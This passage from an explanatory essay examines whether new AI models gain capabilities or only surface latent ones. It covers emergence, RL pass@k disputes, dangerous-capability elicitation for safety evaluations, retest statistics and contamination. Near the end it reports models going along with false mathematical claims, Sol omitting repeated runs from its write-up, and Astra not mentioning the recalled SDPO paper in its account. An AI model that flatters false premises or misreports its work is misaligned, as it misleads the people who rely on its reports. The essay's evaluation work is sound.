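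Drawing out a skill can take expert work as well as training data. A skill that takes an expert three weeks of work on prompts and tools is hidden in practice, even if the final prompt is one line long. Hours are harder to compare than bits because they depend on the expert, but they are a better guide to how soon the public is likely to come across the skill.

### Allowing for what tests miss

The easiest precaution is to test a model in the setup its users will have. ARC Prize had good reasons for using a plain harness, but a safety evaluator who did the same would have underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of three. When METR (2026) evaluated Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness. It also gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, which helps because refusals can hide what a model can do.

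Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two ways developers support a claim that a model can't do something dangerous. They can prompt a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and use it for many tests. Or they can fine-tune a model on the particular dangerous task. Fine-tuning takes more work, but it would have been the much safer choice for Llama and Mistral in the experiments above.

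Even fine-tuning needs good demonstrations. In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous biological and hacking skills by training it on answers from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results with mediocre teachers weaken the conclusions that can be drawn from such a test. The problem gets worse as models improve, because there may be no human or older model that can demonstrate the most dangerous skills.

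Companies can also leave room for error in their rules. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, called for a new full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure the improvements. Such a rule allows for techniques invented after the first test, but it would not have helped with Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, because the two settings that tripled the score already existed and the testers had left them off.

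OpenAI assigns models to broad classes of risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including Luna, the cheapest, as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Somewhat underestimating Luna's hacking ability would therefore not have changed its class. The same card places all three models below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, where an underestimate could put a model in the wrong class.

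A fixed safety margin is hard to choose because the gap varies so much between models. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability, the danger line was 60 percent, and a developer added safeguards at 35 percent. That 25-point margin matches the gain OpenAI found for Sol. GPT-6 Astra would have triggered the safeguards in its first test. Opus 5, with an official score of 30 percent, would have been released without them, and if Strands Agents' result is right, its users could then have reached almost 100 percent.

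## Whether training creates capabilities or brings out existing ones

Researchers who work with locked models know the skill is there because they trained the model to have it before hiding it. Nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary model. When a bigger or longer-trained model solves problems that its predecessor failed, the training may have added a skill or only made an existing one easier to reach. Researchers have argued over this twice, first about model size and then about reinforcement learning.

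### Sudden jumps in larger models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better. On a test of short addition and multiplication problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

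Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If the smaller models really lack an ability, elicitation could not have brought it out.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump usually comes from the scoring. For example, a model might have to write a five-digit sum, with the same probability of getting each digit right, and receive credit only if all five are right.

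| Each digit right | Whole sum right | Wrong digits per sum, on average | Chance of at least one right sum in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 | 3% |
| 40% | 1% | 3 | 64% |
| 60% | 8% | 2 | over 99% |
| 80% | 33% | 1 | over 99% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 | over 99% |

If five models of increasing size had these success rates, counting wrong digits would show steady improvement. Counting correct sums would instead show two models that apparently can't add, one that hardly can, and two that can. On a test of 100 sums, the weakest model would nearly always score zero, even though it is 32 times better than random guessing.

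Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers in the same outputs. When they kept the strict scoring but wrote many more test questions, even the smallest model they tried, with 350 million parameters, scored above chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

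This explanation is convincing for arithmetic, and it supports the view that the older model could already do it, at least at a low rate. But Wei and colleagues had considered the same explanation a year earlier and thought it incomplete at best. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey of the dispute, argues that Schaeffer and colleagues defined a jump too strictly. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent from four models of increasing size would not have qualified.

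All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the famous jumps in ability, but later work also found jumps that remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marks on MMLU with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This measure can rise by small amounts, yet it stayed flat until the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

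### Success rates too low for ordinary tests

If a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, an ordinary test will record a zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues measured such rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), using a method they call PassUntil. The model keeps attempting a problem until it has succeeded once or twice, and the estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by attempts. They stopped at about 100,000 attempts if none had succeeded.

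They trained a series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that on several tasks the success rate followed a simple law:

p = exp(−c × N^(−α))

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants for the task. Every time N grows by a given factor, the logarithm of the success rate p shrinks towards zero by a fixed factor. Suppose each step up in size halves this logarithm. If the first model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the next four succeed 0.3, 6, 24 and 49 percent of the time. An ordinary test would show nothing for the first model and hardly anything for the second, so the ability would seem to arrive with the third or fourth.

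Before training the largest model, Hu and colleagues used the smaller ones to predict its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They predicted 5.987 percent, and it scored 5.990 percent. Their predictions were less accurate elsewhere. On a task that asks which film a row of emojis represents, the same method predicted 0.31 percent and the model scored 0.26 percent.

This is the best evidence that a low success rate can be a real early stage of a capability, because a model producing only noise would not improve so regularly with size. But Hu and colleagues also found exceptions in the same experiments when they tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an odd pattern from a few examples. On five tasks, the success rate grew faster than the law predicts. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts.

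The need to get many steps right in a row can't explain the faster growth. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the law, a chain of steps improves more slowly than the law predicts, because the hardest step limits it. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. They tested this only loosely, by checking that the explanation fits the curves. If they are right, the small model's rare successes come from a different and worse mechanism than the large model's frequent ones, so it would be misleading to say that both models have the same capability and differ only in how often they succeed.

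PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing gets one question in four right and hides small improvements. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used another method to predict jumps in scores. They fine-tuned weak models on a task, using different amounts of data, and noted how good a model had to be before its score rose above chance. With more data, weaker models scored above chance. The researchers then fitted a curve to these points and extended it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict when a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

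"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" predicted when scores would jump on MMLU and on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, using models trained with about a quarter of the compute the jump required. For a commonsense quiz and a grammar test, it needed models trained with about half the required compute. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, Meta's Llama 2 scored 0.16 percent at best, with 70 billion parameters. The paper predicted that a version with about 325 billion would start to succeed, but Meta never built one, so the prediction can't be checked.

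A fourfold lead in training compute is modest, less than many companies add from one model generation to the next. Snell and colleagues also leave open whether the fine-tuning brings out a latent capability or speeds up learning that would otherwise have needed a better model. One way to find out would be to measure how much information the model takes from the examples, as Donoway and colleagues do.

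### Skills that exist before prompts reveal them

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found models at a stage when they had learned a skill but ordinary prompts didn't yet bring it out. They trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which the models had never seen. To draw one, a model has to treat size and colour as separate properties.

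With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs got this right after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The researchers also tried adjusting the model's internal activity in the direction that represents "blue", and exaggerating the colour in the prompt by asking for a bluer blue than they wanted. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. Before that point, none of the three methods worked.

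These models lacked the skill at first, then had it in a hidden form, and in some runs it stayed hidden. Someone testing with ordinary prompts would have been right to report that the model lacked the skill at 5,000 steps, but wrong to report this at 7,000. Park and colleagues saw something similar with photographs of celebrities. After two million steps, a model still didn't draw women in hats when asked, but it could when the researchers adjusted its internal activity.

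These are image models doing very simple tasks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a related result in language models. The researchers patched a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another, by overwriting their activity while the model ran. This brought out capabilities before they arose naturally in training. The result shows that the model lacked only a small piece, but the researchers supplied it, much as Ma supplied a hint to GPT-5.5.

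*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that chance partly determines when a capability arises. Its models were trained on addition and then tested on longer numbers. They differed only in the random numbers used to set up their training, but their results fell into two separate clusters, even when performance was measured on a continuous scale. If large commercial models behave this way too, a new model may have an ability that its predecessor lacks by chance, and training the predecessor again with the same recipe but different random numbers might have produced that ability.

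Abilities that appear suddenly during training can still be predictable. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings and watched for the ability to continue a repeated pattern. A simpler component always formed first, and its timing predicted almost perfectly when the ability would follow (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically with 15 percent of training still to go before the ability appeared. This method works only if researchers already know which component to look for, and they don't know which one to look for in the case of disproving conjectures.

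### What reinforcement learning changes

The second dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Many people believed that this training taught models new ways to reason, as similar methods had taught computers to play Go. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after the training, allowing both up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and a version of Meta's Llama on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

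In one experiment, they tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH set, and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
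| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training quadrupled the success rate on problems the model had practised and nearly tripled it on new ones. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved about 43 more of the new problems than the fully trained model. On Minerva, another mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

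Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes good solutions more likely but adds none that the base model couldn't already produce. They compared the problems that each model solved at least once. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition with 30 problems, the trained model solved 19, and the base model solved all of those and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

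Some results in their tables fit this pattern less well. They tried six training algorithms, and three produced models that scored slightly higher than the base model on the new Omni-MATH problems when given 256 attempts. On MATH500, an easier test, all six did. The differences are small, often only a few problems. So after moderate training, the trained and base models can solve about the same number of problems, and the base model's clear advantage appears only when training goes on for longer.

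Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts the two were given. Yue and colleagues regard this as a real expansion of what the small model can do.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model that gets 1,024 attempts at a problem may reach the right answer by chance. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The paper argues that reinforcement learning does improve reasoning on this stricter measure, because it favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer.

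Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some solutions by hand, choosing problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts, since these are the most likely to involve luck. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for five of six and the trained model for four of six, with one unclear case left out.

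So luck doesn't explain most of the base model's successes on GSM8K. The AIME sample is too small to support much of a conclusion, and it can be hard to judge whether reasoning is sound. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct examples contains two mistakes that cancel out. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so their difference is correct, and so is the final answer of 73. The method is sound, so the answer wasn't a blind guess, but a strict grader would reject the solution, and a mathematician could not use a proof with errors like these.

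The programming results showed the same pattern as the mathematics results, and they are harder to attribute to luck because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

### Problems that move in and out of reach

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving others. As training went on, the losses increasingly cancelled the gains, so neither was visible in the total number of problems solved.

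The study then trained separate models on problems of different difficulty. A model trained only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts later solved more problems than the base model, with 256 attempts at each. Training on problems the model could already solve could lower the number it solved, and the easier the problems, the larger the drop. On this view, the shrinkage that Yue and colleagues saw is a side effect of training on easy problems for too long.

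*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) offers a similar explanation for why earlier studies disagreed. In its experiments, reinforcement learning left a model's internal representations largely unchanged, so the model mostly got better at easy problems. Learning from hard problems extended what it could solve but also made it forget some easy ones. Where there is little forgetting, as on tasks unlike the ones it practised, the gains show up in the total. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* likewise recommends that researchers report which problems the base model solved but the trained model could not, as well as the final score.

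However, "unsolvable" here means only that 256 attempts failed. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time. Some problems will switch between "unsolvable" and "solvable" by chance, even if training changes nothing. Others may become solvable because the model's success rate on them rose from one in 1,000 to one in 50. That is a large improvement, but someone who counts very low success rates as a capability would say the model already had it.

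*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), another study from November, reaches the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. Bangera and Gupta take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That is reasonable for the 94.5 percent of problems it could already solve, but the 2.4-point increase still needs explaining.

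Their second experiment is more informative. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. If training had given the model a better grasp of what a mistake is, the classifiers should have improved. Their accuracy stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 points measured during the model's training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But training had raised the model's score by only about three points, so there may have been little new understanding to find.

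### New combinations of old skills

Nearly everyone accepts that reinforcement learning uses skills the base model already has. It is harder to say whether this training can teach a model to combine them, and whether a new combination counts as a new capability.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that Lifan Yuan and colleagues found reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have. Its own result was more limited. Its models had learned to solve short algebra problems, and reinforcement learning then trained them on chains of three to five such problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Models that had already seen examples of two-part chains improved a great deal. Models that had seen only single problems didn't improve at all, although they could solve every part. In this study, reinforcement learning extended an existing ability to chain problems but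 did not create it.

*OMEGA* (2025) also found that models have difficulty combining skills. After training on two mathematical skills, the models often scored above 69 percent on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. Their scores stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

Models handle combined problems much better after training on combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters trained on pairs of linked problems scored 74 percent on a test that linked three problems at a time, compared with 46 percent for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practicing those skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

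Counting solved problems can miss this kind of learning. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 26 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 7 + 5). They recorded the structure of each solution as well as whether it was right. After reinforcement learning, models handled more numbers than they had practised with and found solutions with structures they had never seen in training.

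The unit distance disproof combined known ideas, so GPT-5.5 might have known all of them and still had almost no chance of combining them. Whether its successor has a new capability or uses old ones better depends on whether being able to combine those ideas counts as a capability in itself.

### Matching a trained model without training

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, a better way of drawing answers from the base model should achieve the same results. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tested this. Its method favours whole texts to which the base model assigns a high probability. It does this by raising the probability of each possible text to a power greater than 1 and rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent.

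Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent. Raising these to the fourth power and rescaling gives 61, 19 and 19 percent. If the first answer is right, the success rate rises by half, even though the model has learned nothing. If the second is right, the success rate falls. The method can therefore help only if the model's more likely answers tend to be its better ones.

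The method repeatedly revises a draft to make likely texts more common, since listing every possible text is impossible. It uses no checker and no further training. With this method, a single answer from the base model was about as good as one from a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning algorithm, and sometimes better.

This is stronger evidence than the comparisons at 256 attempts, because nobody has to pick the right answer out of many wrong ones. The base model could already get that score, given more test-time compute. But the method may not match a model trained with more reinforcement learning. It also can't help much when nearly all of the model's likely answers are wrong, which is likely for a conjecture that most mathematicians believed.

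### Why the number of attempts has to be fixed

Given enough attempts, a model that gives every text some probability will almost certainly solve any problem that has a solution, so its pass@k approaches 1. If k has no limit, then, every base model "contains" every solution. The same is true of UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary model that picks tokens at random, so we can't learn anything about training from this fact about base models.

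Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That is the right kind of answer, but a practical number of attempts isn't enough by itself, because on some tasks 1,024 random guesses would probably include a correct answer. The table gives the chance that blind guessing succeeds at least once.

| Task | 10 guesses | 256 guesses | 1,024 guesses | 100,000 guesses |
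|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four options | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 1% | 23% | 64% | over 99% |
| Five-digit number | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 63% |

The number of AIME problems a model solves in 1,024 attempts each is very weak evidence about its reasoning, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem could expect to get 19 of the 30 right, the same number as Yue and colleagues' trained model and four fewer than their base model. Their models didn't guess blindly, and Yue and colleagues filtered and checked some of the problems to account for lucky guesses.

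The choice of k also determines which improvements a comparison can detect. If training raises a success rate from 2 to 60 percent, pass@256 hardly changes, because it was already above 99 percent. If the rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, pass@256 goes from about 0.03 to 2.5 percent, and most tests would show no change. Pass@256 is sensitive only to changes in success rates somewhere near one in 256. A study that finds the same pass@256 before and after training may therefore have missed large gains on both easier and harder problems.

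The sampling rule can also make a base model look less capable than it is. Yue and colleagues, like many others, used a setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step. A solution that needs one of the discarded tokens then has a probability of zero, so no number of attempts will produce it unless the setting is changed. A claim that a base model can solve a problem with enough attempts, or that it never can, is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the sampling rule, the number of attempts and the success rate of guessing.

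### What carries over to commercial models

The studies of reinforcement learning compare a base model with a further trained version of the same model. Successive commercial models usually differ in both their base models and their post-training, and customers can rarely access either base model. Retesting last year's model therefore means testing a version that has already been through reinforcement learning. If that training made the model stop producing some rare solutions, as it did in the study by Yue and colleagues, the retest could fail even though the base model would have succeeded.

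Some pairs of models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, come closer to the experiments because their pretraining losses are similar. Even so, the experiments don't establish that o3 only does more reliably what GPT-4o could do with a few hundred attempts. They used small models, a few hundred training steps and problems with a single answer. Companies train for much longer, and on tasks where a model uses tools and reacts to the results. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that this kind of training might produce new abilities.

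The term "base model" has also become less clear since 2025. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, describes a reasoning stage before the post-training that turns such a model into a product. It also notes that other recent base models can occasionally solve difficult problems without any examples. If a 2026 base model solves a competition problem, its developers may have deliberately taught it to do so. A company can also train a new model on solutions written by a stronger unreleased one. This is distillation, the method that did extend the range of problems a small model could solve.

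When the base model changes, the research on scale is the better guide, but size alone is a poor way to rank models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, did about as well as guessing. A 62-billion-parameter version of Google's later PaLM did better than guessing on these tasks, with less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and design changes may explain the difference.

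If GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's internal model share a base model, the research on reinforcement learning makes it more likely that GPT-5.5 had some small chance of finding the unit distance disproof without a hint. That research has little bearing on the two models if their base models differ. The regular growth that Hu and colleagues measured would still make a low success rate plausible for GPT-5.5, but they measured it on short programs and puzzles, in models with at most 2.4 billion parameters.

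## How to retest an earlier model and read the result

Experiments on small models can change how plausible it is that GPT-5.5 could have disproved the unit distance conjecture without help, but only more runs of GPT-5.5 can settle the question. The retests published so far are inconclusive because some testers supplied a hint, as Xiao Ma did, and others couldn't run the newer model for comparison, as Semgrep couldn't with Mythos. A more convincing retest would follow these steps.

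1. Write down the claim, and what will count as success, before the first run.
2. Obtain the exact earlier version of the model.
3. Give the old and new models the same prompt, harness, tools and budget.
4. Run both many times without hints, in a new conversation each time.
5. Add hints one at a time, from the vaguest to the most specific, and run both models again at each level.
6. Have experts judge the outputs without knowing which model produced them.
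7. Publish all the results, including the failures.

### Fixing the claim and the setup

The claim "GPT-5.5 could already do it" is too vague to test. A testable version is that GPT-5.5 disproves the conjecture in at least 1 percent of runs, with no hint, no web access and at most $50 of computing per run. The test also needs a definition of success, such as a proof that two number theorists accept with at most small corrections.

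An Epoch AI experiment shows how much can depend on that definition. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes asking AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15 percent because Sol's method made training much slower and part of its gain was luck. Testers who choose between such measures after seeing the results can make a model look better or worse.

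Testers can also write down what they expect before a run. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that members of CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, did this. Dated predictions make it harder for either side to claim afterwards that it had expected the result all along.

Using the same setup for both models can be unfair to the old one if someone wrote the prompt for the new one. Testers could therefore compare the models twice, once with the same plain setup for both and once with the best setup they can find for each in, say, two days of work. They should look for that setup using similar problems with known answers, because someone who adjusts a prompt until it works on the target problem is likely to put hints in it.

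"The same budget" can also mean either equal spending or equal numbers of tokens. If the new model costs five times as much per token, $50 buys five times as many tokens from the old one. A comparison at equal spending shows which model gives better results for the money, while one at equal token counts shows which performs better with the same amount of output.

For the unit distance conjecture, the vaguest hint might be to try both proving and disproving it. The next could be that a disproof exists, and later ones could follow the question sheet that Gowers imagined. The strongest possible hint is the whole solution, and if a model fails even with that, a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the human researchers' paper, and the model still didn't match their results.

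Judges may read a proof more charitably if they know that it came from a famous new model. Testers can remove the models' names, shuffle the outputs, and add solutions with deliberate errors to measure how often the judges miss them. The judges should also check the work itself, not just the model's summary. In Epoch AI's experiment, Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out.

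Publishing failed attempts matters because retests are cheap enough for many people to try. Suppose an old model succeeds once in 500 runs on average, and 20 people each run it 20 times. There is a 55 percent chance that at least one of them will see a success. If only that person posts about it, readers will see one success in 20 runs and conclude that the model succeeds 25 times as often as it does.

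Companies should report their failures too. Hoel asks in The Intrinsic Perspective whether OpenAI rewrote its prompt a million times before the internal model succeeded. OpenAI could have answered by publishing the number of prompts it tried.

### Controls

Running the new model in the same setup as the old one tests whether the setup works. If the new model succeeds half the time for its developer but fails all 20 of the tester's runs, something is almost certainly wrong with the tester's setup, and the old model's failures there are little evidence that it lacked the capability.

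Giving the same hints to a still older model, preferably one that nearly everyone expects to fail, helps check whether the hints give away too much. Suppose GPT-5.5 fails without hints but succeeds in half its runs after being told which number systems to use. If GPT-5, released eight months earlier, does equally well with that hint, the hint may contain most of the solution. If GPT-5 still fails every time, GPT-5.5 must have some capability that GPT-5 lacks.

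Testers also need to know how often guessing would succeed. In a search for software flaws, they could count how many real flaws a simple program catches by flagging functions at random, or by flagging every function that copies data into memory.

Some hints may help only because they lead the model to work longer. Testers can check this by replacing the hint with a sentence that contains no information about the solution, such as "This problem is important, so take as long as you need." If that sentence helps as much as saying that a disproof exists, the hint helped mainly by making the model work longer.

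A false hint tests whether the model just accepts what it is told. Testers tell the model that someone has refuted a statement that is actually true, choosing one whose proof the model can't have seen. A model that merely complies will produce a "disproof" nearly every time, while one with good judgement will sometimes reply that it can't find a refutation or that the statement looks true.

Models sometimes go along with false claims. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev altered mathematics competition problems to make their statements false, then asked models to prove them. Even GPT-5, which did best, went along with the false statement 29 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but testers would have to check the version they are using.

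A correct disproof from GPT-5.5 would still count even if the model also claimed to disprove true statements, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on why the model produced it. But such a model would be much less useful on problems whose answer nobody knows. Suppose someone tells it that 100 conjectures have all been refuted, when only ten are false. If it claims to disprove every one, at least 90 of its disproofs are wrong, and a mathematician has to find out which.

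False hints matter even more for tasks without a strict check, because a model told that a function contains a flaw can nearly always find something to report. The repaired FreeBSD function in AISLE's test worked much like a false hint, and most of the small models failed on it.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose the old model fails in all of n independent runs. Its success rate could still be above zero, but not by much if n is large. The usual upper limit is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

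(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 percent upper limit. The table assumes that each run costs $50, so the last column divides $50 by this limit to give the lowest average cost per success consistent with the observed failures.

| Failed runs (n) | Total cost | Upper limit on success rate | Lowest average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $250 | 45% | $110 |
| 20 | $1,000 | 14% | $360 |
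| 60 | $3,000 | 4.9% | $1,030 |
| 300 | $15,000 | 1.0% | $5,030 |
| 3,000 | $150,000 | 0.1% | $50,100 |

If a model fails all 20 runs, testers can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below about 14 percent. The rate could still be 5 percent, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 runs 36 percent of the time. To exclude a rate of 1 percent with the same confidence, testers need about 300 runs, all of them failures, which cost $15,000.

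The last column suggests a rule of thumb. Whatever a run costs, a success probably costs, on average, at least a third of what testers have spent without getting one. If they have spent $15,000 on failed runs, for example, any success from the old model would probably cost about $5,000 or more on average.

Now suppose that the new model succeeds in ten of 20 runs, or once per $100. Its true success rate is probably between 27 and 73 percent. If the old model fails all 20 of its runs, the new one is clearly better, because two equally good models would differ this much only about once in 2,300 times. But 20 failures don't show that the old model lacked the ability. It might still succeed in 10 percent of runs, or once per $500, and many people would say that a model with that success rate can already do the task.

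If the old model succeeds once in 20 runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 percent. It might succeed so rarely that hardly anyone would see it happen, or as often as one time in four, so it is worth doing more runs.

Testers should fix the number of runs beforehand or report that they stopped at the first success. A model with a 5 percent success rate will succeed at least once in its first three runs 14 percent of the time. A tester who stops after a success on the third run and reports one success in three overstates the model's success rate more than sixfold.

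The upper limit applies only to the setup tested. If testers spread 300 failed runs evenly over ten prompts, the average success rate across the prompts is probably below 1 percent, but the limit for any one prompt is nearly 10 percent because each had only 30 runs. With a fixed number of runs, testing more prompts leaves fewer runs for each. Since the best prompt can be far better than the average one, a sensible compromise is to try many prompts on easier problems first, then use most of the runs on the two or three that work best.

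### From result to verdict

The table applies when the new model succeeds about half the time without a hint and the controls gave no reason to distrust the test.

| Result for the old model | Verdict on the old model | What the new model added |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds reliably without hints | It could already do the task, and people had not tried it or had not noticed | Little or nothing on this task |
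| Succeeds rarely without hints | It could already do the task at a low rate | Reliability, and a lower cost per success |
| Succeeds only with hints | It could do the part of the work that the hints left to it | The ability to do the rest without help |
| Never succeeds within the budget | Its success rate in this setup is probably below 3/n | A new capability or a large fall in cost |

The meaning of the third result depends on which hints the old model needed. If it needed only to be told to try both a proof and a disproof, it could practically have done the task alone, because a harness could supply that instruction. If it succeeded only after someone named the right number systems, it lacked the central idea.

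The last result doesn't prove that the old model was incapable, but anyone who thinks a bigger budget or a better prompt would help should specify it so that someone can test it.

Each verdict applies to only one task. To make a claim about research mathematics in general, testers would have to repeat the procedure on a sample of problems they chose in advance.

### Contamination

Epoch AI's experiment also shows how contamination can spoil a comparison between models. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and blocked their internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, so they had to invent a method rather than recall one.

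Epoch AI also tested newer models that came out before it finished its write-up. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but Owen and Bye believe this was mostly because its training data included the paper. Astra built its method from a partial version of SDPO and searched the code it was given for that name, but never mentioned SDPO in its account of its work. Fable 5.1 also tried to recreate SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly.

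GPT-6 Astra's better scores in this experiment don't show that it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at inventing training methods, though it may be, because Astra could recall a method that Sol would have had to invent.

Contamination in training data therefore usually helps the newer model and makes its capability look newer than it is. Web search during a retest can have the opposite effect, because an older model that finds the newer model's solution online will seem to have had the capability all along.

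Benchmarks that stay public for years have the same problem. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks that became a standard measure of progress. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended replacing it, partly because the tasks had leaked into training data and partly because some of the tests used to grade answers were faulty.

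The simplest protection against contamination is to turn off web search and use a version of the old model that finished training before the announcement. Testers can also ask the model about the result in separate conversations and search its reasoning for telltale names, as Epoch AI did with Astra. These checks can reveal contamination but can't rule it out, since a model may use something it has read without naming it.

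### Getting hold of the old model

The same model name can refer to different sets of parameters at different times. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 84 percent of the time, and the June version 51 percent. Someone who retested "GPT-4" that summer and got bad results would have learned little about what the March version could do.

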